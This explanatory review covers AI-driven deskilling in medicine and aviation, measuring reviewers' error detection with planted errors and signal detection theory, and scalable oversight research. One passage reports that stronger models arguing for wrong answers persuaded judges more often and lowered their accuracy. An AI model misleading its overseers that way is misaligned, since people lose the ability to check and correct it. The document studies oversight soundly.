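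Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a Japanese centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, detection rates without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high rates seem to have improved. However, doctors could have improved for other reasons over that time, which could have masked some harm from AI.

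In the Japanese results, doctors found more large adenomas without AI than with it, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. A letter about these results, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. If so, the adenoma detection rate is a poor measure of skill, since a tiny growth counts as much as a large one. But a doctor would not easily overlook a large cancer, so the rooms without AI may also have happened to get sicker patients, even though the researchers matched the two groups on recorded characteristics.

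### What do pilots forget?

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues examined how prolonged use of automation affects pilots' ability to fly by hand. According to Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, the pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they seldom practised. Their mental skills, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, had declined more. Gan and Gan cite a 1990s review that found, more generally, that unused cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones.

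Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann's *Flying the needles* (2016) is less reassuring about manual control. It had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach, a landing approach with exact guidance, by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school did. Perhaps the findings differ from those of Casner and colleagues because a precision approach demands finer control than the tasks they used. But the researchers didn't assign pilots to practise more or less, so the link with practice could also exist because better pilots choose to fly by hand more often.

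These results are somewhat worrying for professional reviewers, because checking a diagnosis or a legal argument is mostly mental work. A physician has to keep the whole case in mind and notice what doesn't fit, which is more like tracking an aircraft's position than holding the aircraft steady. If the results for pilots carry over, long experience may not protect the skill of a senior physician who no longer makes diagnoses unaided. But a physician who carefully checks each diagnosis still practises part of that skill, perhaps more than a pilot who reads a position off a map.

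### Learning a task with AI

Pilots and senior physicians at least learned their work before automation took over much of it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested what happens when people learn something new with AI. The participants were 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio. Half could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions.

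Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the group that had used AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group had not finished significantly faster. The largest gap was on debugging questions, which asked participants to find and explain errors in code. Those who worked without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which probably taught them to recognise such errors. Programmers also need this skill when they review code written by AI.

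Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin sorted participants into groups by how they used it. The groups that mostly let it write or fix their code, 12 people in all, averaged less than 40%. The groups that asked it to explain concepts or the code it had written, also 12 people, averaged at least 65%, about the same as people without AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with. Shen and Tamkin also told everyone to work as fast as possible, which may have discouraged learning, and the quiz tested what people remembered immediately after the task.

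Other experiments have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later, but participants who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains when they had to work without it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. What people learn from an assistant may depend largely on whether they ask it to teach them or to do the work for them.

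It isn't clear how much of this applies to medical trainees. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five trials with 3,158 patients and found that less experienced doctors detected more adenomas with AI. The review's priority question for future research is how training with AI affects later performance without it. The Norwegian trial is relevant, but its seven less experienced doctors had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before they used the software.

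### Why a better checker can lead to weaker reviewers

Gan and Gan use a mathematical model to explain why an employer might let its reviewers' skills decline, even if it bears the full cost of every mistake. In the model, reviewers look for errors with the help of an automated checker that is sometimes unavailable. For example, a hospital might have software that checks diagnoses before a physician reviews them.

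The reviewer's skill and the checker both provide evidence about whether an output is wrong, and the model adds the two together. It expresses both in units of the squared sensitivity index, d′². In the illustration, people without special training start at 0.25, so a reviewer with skill *K* and a checker of strength *G* reach

d′² = 0.25 + *K* + *G*.

Extra evidence helps less when there is already more of it. If reviewers are allowed to wrongly reject 5% of correct outputs, raising their skill from 1 to 2 increases the share of errors they detect from about 30% to 44% when they have no checker. The same improvement raises the share from about 59% to 68% with a weak checker (*G* = 2.25), and only from 99.4% to 99.6% with a strong one (*G* = 16).

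Maintaining skill costs money because working by hand is slower and training takes time. In the illustration, reviewers lose 15% of their skill each period unless practice or training replaces it. The employer weighs the cost of maintaining skill against the errors that skill will prevent. A better checker makes skill less valuable while the checker is working, but doesn't change the value of skill during a breakdown. Skill is therefore worth less overall, so the employer pays for less practice.

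Gan and Gan calculated what three employers would do if they differed only in the quality of their checkers. In each case, the checker works properly for a long time and then fails.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first fails | Errors detected ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
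| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the strongest checker, the employer keeps no routine work for practice and pays for only a little training. When the checker fails, reviewers catch 21.5% of errors, not much more than the 12.6% that people without special training would catch. They then start to rebuild their skills, and after ten periods are only about six points behind reviewers who had the weakest checker.

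These numbers come from a simulation. Gan and Gan chose the rate of skill loss, the costs and the frequency of breakdowns for illustration, and a "period" could be a week or a year. The table therefore can't be used to predict how much skill any hospital's reviewers would lose.

The employer's choice isn't obviously bad either. In a long simulation where the checker was down a fifth of the time, the employer with the strongest checker missed 8.8% of errors overall, compared with 15.0% for the employer with the weakest. During breakdowns, however, the employer with the strongest checker missed 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the other. An employer that cares about the average would want the stronger checker, but one that can't tolerate many missed errors during a breakdown would need to pay for more practice than the model's recommended amount.

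A better checker can sometimes make skill more valuable instead of less. In the model, this can happen when the evidence is weak and reviewers are allowed very few false alarms (less than about 2.3%). Neither the reviewer's skill nor the checker alone may then provide enough evidence to justify rejecting an output, so improving one makes the other more valuable. If false alarms are limited to 1%, this happens only while reviewers using the checker detect between about 4% and 28% of errors. It does not happen if the checker lets untrained people detect at least half of the errors. In practice, some tools also make expertise more valuable in ways the formula leaves out, perhaps by producing findings that only a specialist can interpret. And if skill mattered only during breakdowns, improving the checker would not reduce the value of skill.

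The colonoscopy studies don't test this explanation, because the Polish clinics did not save money by cutting practice. Their doctors still carried out every colonoscopy themselves. If AI did weaken their skills, it was probably by changing how they searched. The model also assumes that reviewers make good use of a working checker, which the experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt.

### Which skills are worth keeping?

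Some skills can be lost without causing a problem. One clinician quoted in The Hospitalist treats some deskilling as inevitable and asks what doctors want machines to do for them. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI to calculators and autopilots. Most people who use a calculator no longer need to be good at long division, because calculators rarely fail and a rough estimate is enough to catch a typing mistake.

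Similarly, surgeons now do many abdominal operations laparoscopically, through small cuts with a camera, so younger surgeons get less practice at open operations. Few would want to go back, since patients usually recover faster after laparoscopic surgery. But surgeons still sometimes have to switch to an open operation, for instance when they can't control bleeding. A skill that most patients no longer need can therefore remain essential for a few, and these tend to be the difficult cases that worried Bainbridge.

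Whether a skill is obsolete depends partly on what happens when the machine is wrong or unavailable. A hospital can postpone a routine colonoscopy if the software is down, but it can't postpone reading the brain scan of a patient with a suspected stroke. Gan and Gan note that an organisation may need little or no human skill in reserve if the work can wait or a second, independent system is available. Unnoticed mistakes are harder to plan for because nobody knows to use the backup.

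Training could also replace the practice that automation takes away. Gan and Gan cite a review in which medical simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. A simulator can present rare emergencies far more often than they occur on a ward, though it may not reproduce the full variety of ordinary patients. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off. Some regulators already require a minimum amount of recent hands-on work.

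However, the Polish doctors still did about 47% of their diagnostic colonoscopies without AI after the software arrived. If AI caused the decline in their performance, this much unaided practice did not prevent it. One possible reason is that doctors rarely learn which adenomas they missed, so they may not notice when they start to search less carefully.

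## How can an expert's checking ability be measured?

How often reviewers agree with the software or override it doesn't measure whether they can tell a wrong output from a right one, and neither do their hours of training. A hospital worried about its reviewers' skills will probably look at these figures first, since it already has them.

Suppose the software gets 100 of 1,000 outputs wrong. One reviewer rejects exactly those 100. Another rejects 100 at random and, on average, catches 10 errors and rejects 90 correct outputs. Both have an override rate of 10% and agree with the software 90% of the time.

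Counting changed decisions can also underestimate experts' checking ability. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. Given one wrong and one right rating, the experts expressed less agreement with the wrong one 77% of the time. Yet they revised their own ratings about equally often after wrong AI ratings (21%) and right ones (17%).

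Comparing reviewers with each other has a different weakness. *Ensuring radiology reporting quality across a national lung cancer screening program* (Babar, Selby and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that reads about 85% of England's lung-screening scans and tracks how often each radiologist refers patients for follow-up. Without known answers, the company has to assume that radiologists closer to the average are more often right. Counting the cancers each radiologist finds would be a more direct measure, but only 1% to 1.5% of scans show cancer, so a radiologist who reads 125 scans in a quarter would see one or two.

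Training records are an even weaker measure of checking ability. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had all taken a 20-hour AI course, and planted errors still lowered their scores. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that a checklist of training sessions and stop buttons is cheap but may certify oversight that doesn't work. Their alternative is to test directly whether people catch errors, which they consider expensive.

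### Why false alarms count

In *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026), Neely suggests that executives should plant known errors in the work and measure how often reviewers catch them. This is a good start, but the catch rate is not enough by itself, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error.

In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) asked five hospital physicists to review 20 automatically generated plans for prostate radiotherapy. In four of the plans, the researchers had entered the wrong margin, the extra tissue around the target that allows for movement and error. Two physicists never commented on margins, so they missed all four errors. The other three caught all four but also wrongly flagged 6, 11 and 14 of the 16 plans with correct margins. A score that counted only caught errors would rate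 these three as perfect.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the ability to spot errors from the readiness to object. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. In this model, each output arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer, who rejects the output if that suspicion exceeds a threshold. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but some look fine, and some right outputs look odd.

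The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs the reviewer rejects. A lower threshold raises both. In the standard version of the theory, suspicion follows a bell curve for right outputs and another, equally wide, for wrong ones. The sensitivity index, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

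d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(5%) is −1.645. If the curve for right outputs is centred at 0 and the threshold is at *t*, the false-alarm rate is the share of that curve above *t*, so its z is −*t*. The curve for wrong outputs is centred at d′, so the z of the hit rate is d′ − *t*. The formula works because subtracting the z of the false-alarm rate from the z of the hit rate removes *t* and leaves d′. A reviewer who rejects outputs at random has equal hit and false-alarm rates, and therefore a d′ of zero, however many outputs they reject.

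In one example from Gan and Gan's simulation, an employer's reviewers catch half of the errors on their own and 91.1% with an automated checker. The false alarm rate is 5% in both cases.

| | Errors detected | False alarms | d′ | d′² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers alone | 50.0% | 5% | 1.645 | 2.71 |
| Reviewers with the checker | 91.1% | 5% | 2.993 | 8.96 |
| Target for reviewers alone | 90.0% | 5% | 2.926 | 8.56 |

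In the first row, z(50%) is 0, so d′ is 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. The reviewers would need a d′ of 2.926 to catch 90% of errors on their own, almost as high as the d′ they now reach with the checker. If skill is measured as d′² minus 0.25, the score of people without special training, they would need about 3.4 times their present skill.

If the same reviewers accepted a 20% false-alarm rate, they would catch 78.9% of errors without the checker. Anyone who looked only at the detection rate would see a large improvement, but d′ would still be 1.645.

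The formula also makes it easier to compare some of the experiments described earlier.

| Reviewers | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | All outputs rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 surgeons judging where to cut | 39.4% | 23.1% | 28% | 0.47 |
| 68 nurses and physicians judging written cases | 50.0% | 16.5% | 34% | 0.97 |

The override rates are fairly close, but the nurses and physicians have about twice the surgeons' d′. That doesn't mean they are better reviewers, since the tasks and the errors were different.

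### Designing a test

Gan and Gan also describe how an organisation could test its own reviewers. The organisation first names the kind of error it wants them to catch, because skill at catching one kind may not carry over to another. The radiotherapy physicists, for instance, caught most of the wrong prescriptions with no false alarms but did badly on margins.

The test cases must be new to the reviewers, and independent experts must have established the right answers. Using a second AI model to judge the answers is risky because it may rely on the same mistaken reference material as the first.

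Natural errors make the most realistic test, but they may be too rare. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-written drafts that found six omissions and one invention, a description of procedures that nobody had performed. At that rate, a hospital would have to check about 5,000 drafts by hand to collect 100 inventions. It can instead plant errors in verified outputs, much as software engineers plant faults in code to see whether their tests find them.

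Reviewers then judge comparable sets of cases with and without the tool, and the testers score the tool by itself. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) explains why scoring the tool alone matters in tests for job candidates. If the AI alone succeeds on a question with probability *c*, and a candidate using it succeeds with probability *P*, the question provides only a fraction 1 − *c*/*P* of the information it would otherwise give about the candidate. When the AI alone succeeds 60% of the time and the candidate 80%, three quarters of the information is lost. Testers have to measure *c* again whenever the model changes.

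Repeating the test shows how fast skill fades. If a group's unaided d′² is 2.46 above that of untrained people, and only 2.09 above it after a period without practice, the group has kept 85% of its skill. Real reviewers get some practice, so Gan and Gan would use a regression to separate what people retain from what recorded practice and training add. Chance errors in the earlier scores make skill seem to fade faster than it does, but testers can correct for this by scoring two halves of each test separately.

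### How many cases does it take?

The uncertainty in d′ depends on the number of wrong cases (*n*) and clean cases (*m*). If *H* is the hit rate, *F* the false-alarm rate and φ the height of the bell curve at the matching z, the squared standard error is approximately

*H*(1 − *H*)/(*n*φ(z(*H*))²) + *F*(1 − *F*)/(*m*φ(z(*F*))²).

If reviewers catch 50% of errors and raise false alarms on 5% of clean cases, a test with 100 wrong and 100 clean cases estimates their sensitivity (d′) with a variance of about 0.016 + 0.045, or a standard error of about 0.25. Most of the uncertainty comes from the clean cases, which would produce only about five false alarms. Using 400 clean cases lowers the standard error to about 0.16, while using 400 wrong cases instead lowers it only to 0.22. It therefore makes sense to add clean cases, which are usually also easier to find.

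A test with 100 wrong and 100 correct pieces of advice can easily show that reviewers who catch half of the errors fall short of a 90% target. The gap in d′, a measure of how well reviewers tell wrong advice from correct advice, is about five standard errors. The test is much worse at ranking individual reviewers. Even if one caught 50% of the errors and another 75%, both with 5% false alarms, the difference in d′ would fall just short of statistical significance.

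Early fading is even harder to detect. In the simulation, one period without practice would lower d′ from 1.645 to about 1.53. To detect that drop reliably, a hospital would need roughly 7,000 wrong and 7,000 clean cases in each round, for example by pooling the results of 70 reviewers who each judged 100 of each kind. It could also wait longer between tests, so that the loss is larger.

Very small tests can give absurd results. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite z-score, so testers often adjust each rate by adding 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of cases. With this correction, the three radiotherapy physicists who checked margins get d′ values of about 1.6, 0.8 and 0.2. The two who never commented on margins get 0.6, entirely because of the correction.

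### Telling deference from shared blind spots

Testing the reviewers and the tool separately lets us predict how well they should do together. If their mistakes are independent and the reviewers fully use the tool's evidence, their combined d′² is the sum of their separate d′² values. In the worked example, the checker alone has a d′² of 6.25. Adding the other value, 2.71, gives 8.96, which corresponds to catching 91.1% of errors.

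Suppose a real test found that reviewers with this checker caught only 80% of errors, again with 5% false alarms. Their d′² would be about 6.2, no better than the checker's own, so their skill would have added nothing. They might be deferring to the checker. They might also tend to miss the same errors as the checker, so that combining the two adds little new evidence. If the checker shows only "pass" or "fail", reviewers can't see how strong its evidence is, which accounts for part of the shortfall.

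Gan and Gan treat the shortfall as the combined effect of deference and overlap. To separate the two, testers could check whether reviewers working alone also miss the errors that the tool missed. If they do, the errors overlap. If they catch them alone but let them through when using the tool, they are probably deferring, as the British mammography readers seem to have done. For a single reviewer, though, a test with 100 wrong and 100 clean cases would be too small to establish even the shortfall in this example.

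*Beyond AI advice* (2026) calculates a different d′, based on what people do when the AI contradicts their first answer. Adopting correct advice counts as a hit and adopting wrong advice as a false alarm. Küper's dermatologists adopted correct advice 10% of the time and wrong advice 14% of the time, for a d′ of about −0.2. They were therefore poor at choosing when to defer to the AI, though they may have been good at diagnosis.

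### Fake threats at airports

Many airports already test their X-ray screeners with seeded errors of a sort. Threat image projection software adds pictures of bombs, guns or knives to the X-rays of real passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. When screeners press a button to report a threat, they immediately learn whether it was fake.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these fake threats, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. In the earlier years, about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. That is enough to compare groups, but for decisions about individuals, such as sending someone for retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.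 Reaching 0.9 took 357 to 728 images per screener per half-year, more than the 345 that the average screener saw.

The scores also predicted how well screeners detected real objects. In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint, and screeners found 79% of the items. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the fake threats had nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding the item.

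However, detection rates were higher for the fake threats than in the covert tests, so a screener who finds 90% of the fakes shouldn't be expected to find 90% of real bombs. The rates also rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or got to know the images. As more screeners neared a perfect score, it became harder to tell them apart, and the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189.

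The airport had no usable record of false alarms, because screeners also stop bags for liquids and other ordinary reasons. Buser and colleagues therefore couldn't calculate d′, and a screener could have scored better simply by stopping more bags.

Some fake threats are also recognisable as fakes. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that in about one image in six, the fake threat lay at an unnatural angle to the other items, which made it easier to spot. The effect on the results was small, as they estimate that the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7% without these flaws.

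In the United States, administration was a bigger problem. Screeners whose monthly score fell below a target had to retrain, but nearly 14% of airports sent no results to the national database in 2013, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the congressional audit agency, GAO. The government issued new procedures after GAO's audit. Local staff also ran covert tests, and when an outside contractor repeated them at 40 airports, screeners did worse. Officials suspected that the local tests hadn't stayed secret, because some airports had trouble finding testers the screeners wouldn't recognise. A hospital that tests its own reviewers could easily have the same problem.

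### Planted cases in hospitals

In the closest medical equivalent, Evans and colleagues slipped 100 mammograms with known results into a hospital's routine work. They had to invent names and record numbers, attach plausible histories and keep the cases out of the official reports. They suggest that hospitals could audit radiologists this way if the process became routine. But each radiologist saw only about eight of the 100 cases over nine months, which is far too few to assess one person.

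Several groups have tested reviewers by planting errors in cases outside routine care. For *Development and validation of a checklist*, eight physicists reviewed ten automated radiotherapy plans, five of them with deliberate errors. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, four of five radiation therapists caught every planted error in a set of scans and responded correctly. The fifth named all the errors aloud but was distracted and approved every scan. Testers therefore need to record what reviewers decide as well as what they notice.

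England's lung-screening programme requires all its radiologists to take PERFECTS, a yearly test on selected scans. Those who score far below their peers may have to retake it and discuss their results. Unlike the referral rates, the test has known answers, but it measures how well radiologists read scans, not how well they catch an AI's mistakes.

### What planted errors can miss

In most such tests, the target the expert is looking for is far more common than in practice. The Australian practice sets described in *Radiologist Self-training* contain 60 mammograms, a third of which show cancer. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so the detection rate in a test like this is probably higher than it would be in practice.

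The radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues missed more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory, but they also raised fewer false alarms (20% against 27%). Their d′ was about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. They may have been equally able in both settings and just less willing to report cancer in the clinic. A hospital's reviewers could therefore have a good d′ and still let many errors through in daily work. To find out, the hospital has to plant a few errors in that work, rarely enough not to change how the reviewers behave.

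A test that uses seeded errors also covers only the kinds of mistakes that somebody thought to plant. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems look for them. The best system found 71, and all of them together found 93. The seven that none of them found were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information rather than inserted a mistake. Physicists in the hazard-testing study similarly failed to notice that slices were missing from a scan. A test made up only of false statements would not have revealed this weakness in either case.

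Hospitals can make their tests more realistic by copying mistakes that a biopsy, a complaint or a second opinion later revealed. But these tests still leave out mistakes that nobody has discovered, and a good score is weak evidence that reviewers would catch those.

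## Is there a point after which experts can no longer check, and can it be dated?

The checking window is the period during which expert review of a system's outputs still gives better results than accepting them unreviewed. People who ask when it will close may mean different things. Experts might become unable to tell the system's wrong outputs from its right ones. They might still tell them apart to some degree, but change as many right answers to wrong as wrong answers to right, so that their overrides no longer raise accuracy. Or their overrides might still raise accuracy, but by too little to justify the review.

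As a system improves, review should first stop being worth its cost, then stop adding accuracy, and only then should reviewers become unable to tell wrong outputs from right ones. Review costs money, so it stops being worthwhile before its accuracy gain falls to zero. Reviewers who can't tell wrong outputs from right ones can't raise accuracy by overriding the system, as long as it is right more than half of the time. A hospital may therefore have financial reasons to stop reviewing long before its physicians lose the ability to spot an error.

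### When do overrides stop raising accuracy?

Take a task with two possible answers, such as whether a scan shows cancer, so that overriding a wrong answer always produces the right one. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *h* the share of its errors that the reviewer overrides, and *f* the share of its right answers that the reviewer overrides. Accuracy after review is then

1 − *e* + *e* × *h* − (1 − *e*) × *f*,

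so review raises accuracy only if

*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

For review to improve accuracy, more than half of the overrides have to be right. This gets harder as the machine improves, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers that a reviewer could wrongly override. A reviewer who corrects half of the errors must override fewer than 2.6% of the right answers if the machine is wrong 5% of the time, and fewer than about 0.5% if it is wrong 1% of the time.

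If a reviewer's habits stay fixed, review starts to lower accuracy once the machine's error rate falls below *f*/(*f* + *h*), where *f* is the share of right recommendations the reviewer rejects and *h* is the share of wrong ones. The nurses and physicians who judged written cases rejected 50% of the wrong recommendations and 16.5% of the right ones, so their review would lower the accuracy of any system that was wrong less than about 25% of the time. For the 19 surgeons judging where to cut, the threshold is 37%. The AI they reviewed was wrong about 31% of the time, so accepting everything would have been slightly more accurate.

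Habits can change, though, and a reviewer who knows that errors are rare should demand stronger evidence before overriding. Suppose a reviewer can catch half of the errors while overriding 2.6% of the right answers, which corresponds to a sensitivity index (d′) of 1.94. An ideal reviewer with this ability would override an output only if it was more likely to be wrong than right. In the bell-curve model, if a share *e* of outputs is wrong, this reviewer would set the threshold d′/2 + ln((1 − *e*)/*e*)/d′ standard deviations above the average suspicion for right outputs.

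| Machine's error rate | Errors caught | Right answers overridden | Net reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 1.8% | 28% |
| 5% | 29% | 0.6% | 17% |
| 1% | 8% | 0.04% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.0003% | 0.2% |

An ideal reviewer never makes the results worse overall, because they can always override less, but their contribution shrinks towards zero as the machine improves. Among 10,000 outputs with 100 errors, they would correct about eight errors and spoil about four right answers. Real reviewers seldom know the machine's error rate precisely. If that rate fell from 5% to 1% and a reviewer still caught half of the errors and overrode 2.6% of the right answers, the error rate after review would rise to about 3.1%.

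In this model, the window never closes completely, but only because a bell curve has no end, so a few wrong outputs always look extremely suspicious. Real evidence may have a limit. If the strongest sign of error a reviewer ever sees is 20 times as common in wrong outputs as in right ones, the window would close at an error rate of one in 21, or about 4.8%. Below that rate, no override would be justified.

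The rule also changes when the two kinds of mistake do unequal harm. If leaving an error in place is *k* times as harmful as spoiling a right answer, the reviewer can override *k* times as many right answers before doing net harm. Suppose that missing a cancer is 20 times as harmful as ordering an unnecessary test, and that the machine is wrong in 1% of its all-clears and 1% of its alarms. A reviewer who catches half of the errors can then override up to about 10% of the correct all-clears. For correct alarms the limit is about 0.025%, because overriding one means missing a cancer. A reviewer who helps patients by checking all-clears could therefore harm them by checking alarms with the same accuracy.

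### Chess after Deep Blue

In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but teams of people and programs kept beating programs that played alone. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) dates the last win by an unaided human over an unaided computer to 2005, and reports that by 2017 programs alone had surpassed even the best teams. People therefore remained useful for some years after the machine overtook them, perhaps for as long as two decades. The teams may have lost their advantage before 2017, so that date is only an upper limit. Choosing moves with a program is also a bigger role than approving or rejecting its moves.

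Chess players could find out when experts were no longer able to check the machine, because every game has an undisputed result. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, says that grandmasters could have graded the moves of early programs quite well. By the late 1990s this would have failed, because the moves grandmasters preferred weren't always the ones that won. Instead, programs played each other, and the results showed that they didn't pull far ahead of the best humans until about a decade after Deep Blue. Game results can also date when human-computer teams stopped winning, but only after enough games have been played to show it.

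*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, says that oversight becomes a mere signature when the overseer can no longer do the work unaided. This is a common assumption, and the history of chess also counts against it. The piece cites GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions on which human experts score about 65%. The best GPT-4 result was 39% in late 2023, and the leading model scored about 94% by 2026. These scores are good evidence that models overtook experts on these questions within about three years. They don't establish a date after which experts can no longer check the models, because someone who scores 65% may still know some of the answers that the model gets wrong.

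### Reviewing a model that knows more

AI safety researchers call this problem "scalable oversight", which means supervising a system more capable than its supervisor. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues had people answer difficult questions with the help of an unreliable language model. People using the model did better than either the model alone or people without it, on exam questions from many subjects and on questions about long texts.

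Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that longer conversations went with worse results on the exam questions. People sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. A person and a model can do better together this way than either could alone, even if nobody examines the model's arguments, but the advantage disappears once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

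This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. People may have asked more about harder questions, which they were also more likely to get wrong. The questions about long texts showed no such pattern, so the gain there needs another explanation.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on subjects that most participants knew little about. In the first, 192 people answered two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person saw four questions, chosen so that GPT-3.5's original answer was right for three of them. People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after questioning the model. They would have scored 75% if they had accepted all of its original answers.

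In the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong, 72 people (37.5%) ended up with the right one. By the override inequality, people who corrected errors at that rate could lose up to 12.5% of the model's right answers before their accuracy fell below the model's. Their overall accuracy implies that they lost about 18%. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.6, so people had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but they still lowered accuracy. Even an ideal reviewer with a d′ of 0.6 would have raised accuracy only from 75% to about 75.3%. The participants' own ability to check may have been lower than this d′ suggests, because in 20 of the 72 corrected cases the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation.

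Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They did better than the others when the model was wrong. They also scored higher overall, 73% to the others' 69%, but that difference could be due to chance.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions and could spend about 20 minutes researching each one online. They saw GPT-4's written answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and half of them also saw its suggestions for what to look up. Both groups did about as well as the model, scoring 73% with the suggestions and 74% without. Their research made them more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones, even when they earned $15 for each correct answer. They probably took any confirmed detail as support for the whole answer.

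Ten other people did the same research without seeing the model's answers and scored 73%. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone who had seen the answers. If the model and these researchers made unrelated mistakes, someone who combined their evidence perfectly could have reached about 82%. Their mistakes probably overlapped, since some questions are hard for everyone. Still, the result suggests that people who could improve on a model's answers may fail to do so because of how they check them.

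None of this tests experts, and the models are old, so it matters how checking changes as the gap between reviewer and model grows. Recchia and colleagues describe several attempts to find out. In one, Khan and colleagues had a model argue for an answer that was right only half the time. Stronger models persuaded the judges more often, and the judges became less accurate. In another, by Engels and colleagues (2025), judges tried to identify the right answer by following a debate between models. More capable judges did better, but the debaters' capability made no difference.

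The second result may not mean that a judge can keep up as the debaters improve. The questions stayed equally difficult throughout, so the more capable judges may simply have known more of the answers. To find out whether oversight still works as the gap in ability grows, researchers would need to make the questions harder as the models improve. They also can't assume that checking work is easier than doing it. Recchia and colleagues cite a study in which language models often failed to show that a subtly faulty program was wrong, even when they could write a correct one.

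### Would patients do better without the physician?

Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and three co-authors argue that medicine is approaching the point at which a physician's involvement makes AI perform worse. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026), they claim that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at gathering information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing guideline-based treatment and managing chronic diseases. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and physicians get less practice. They predict that superior autonomous AI will likely be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030", as quoted in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

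Their argument depends on the premise that once AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than the two together. They cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. Teams usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger partner, but did better than either alone when the human was stronger. But as Recchia and colleagues note, teams tended to lose accuracy in making decisions and to gain in creating content. In the experiments from 2022 and 2023, teams did about as well on average as their better member.

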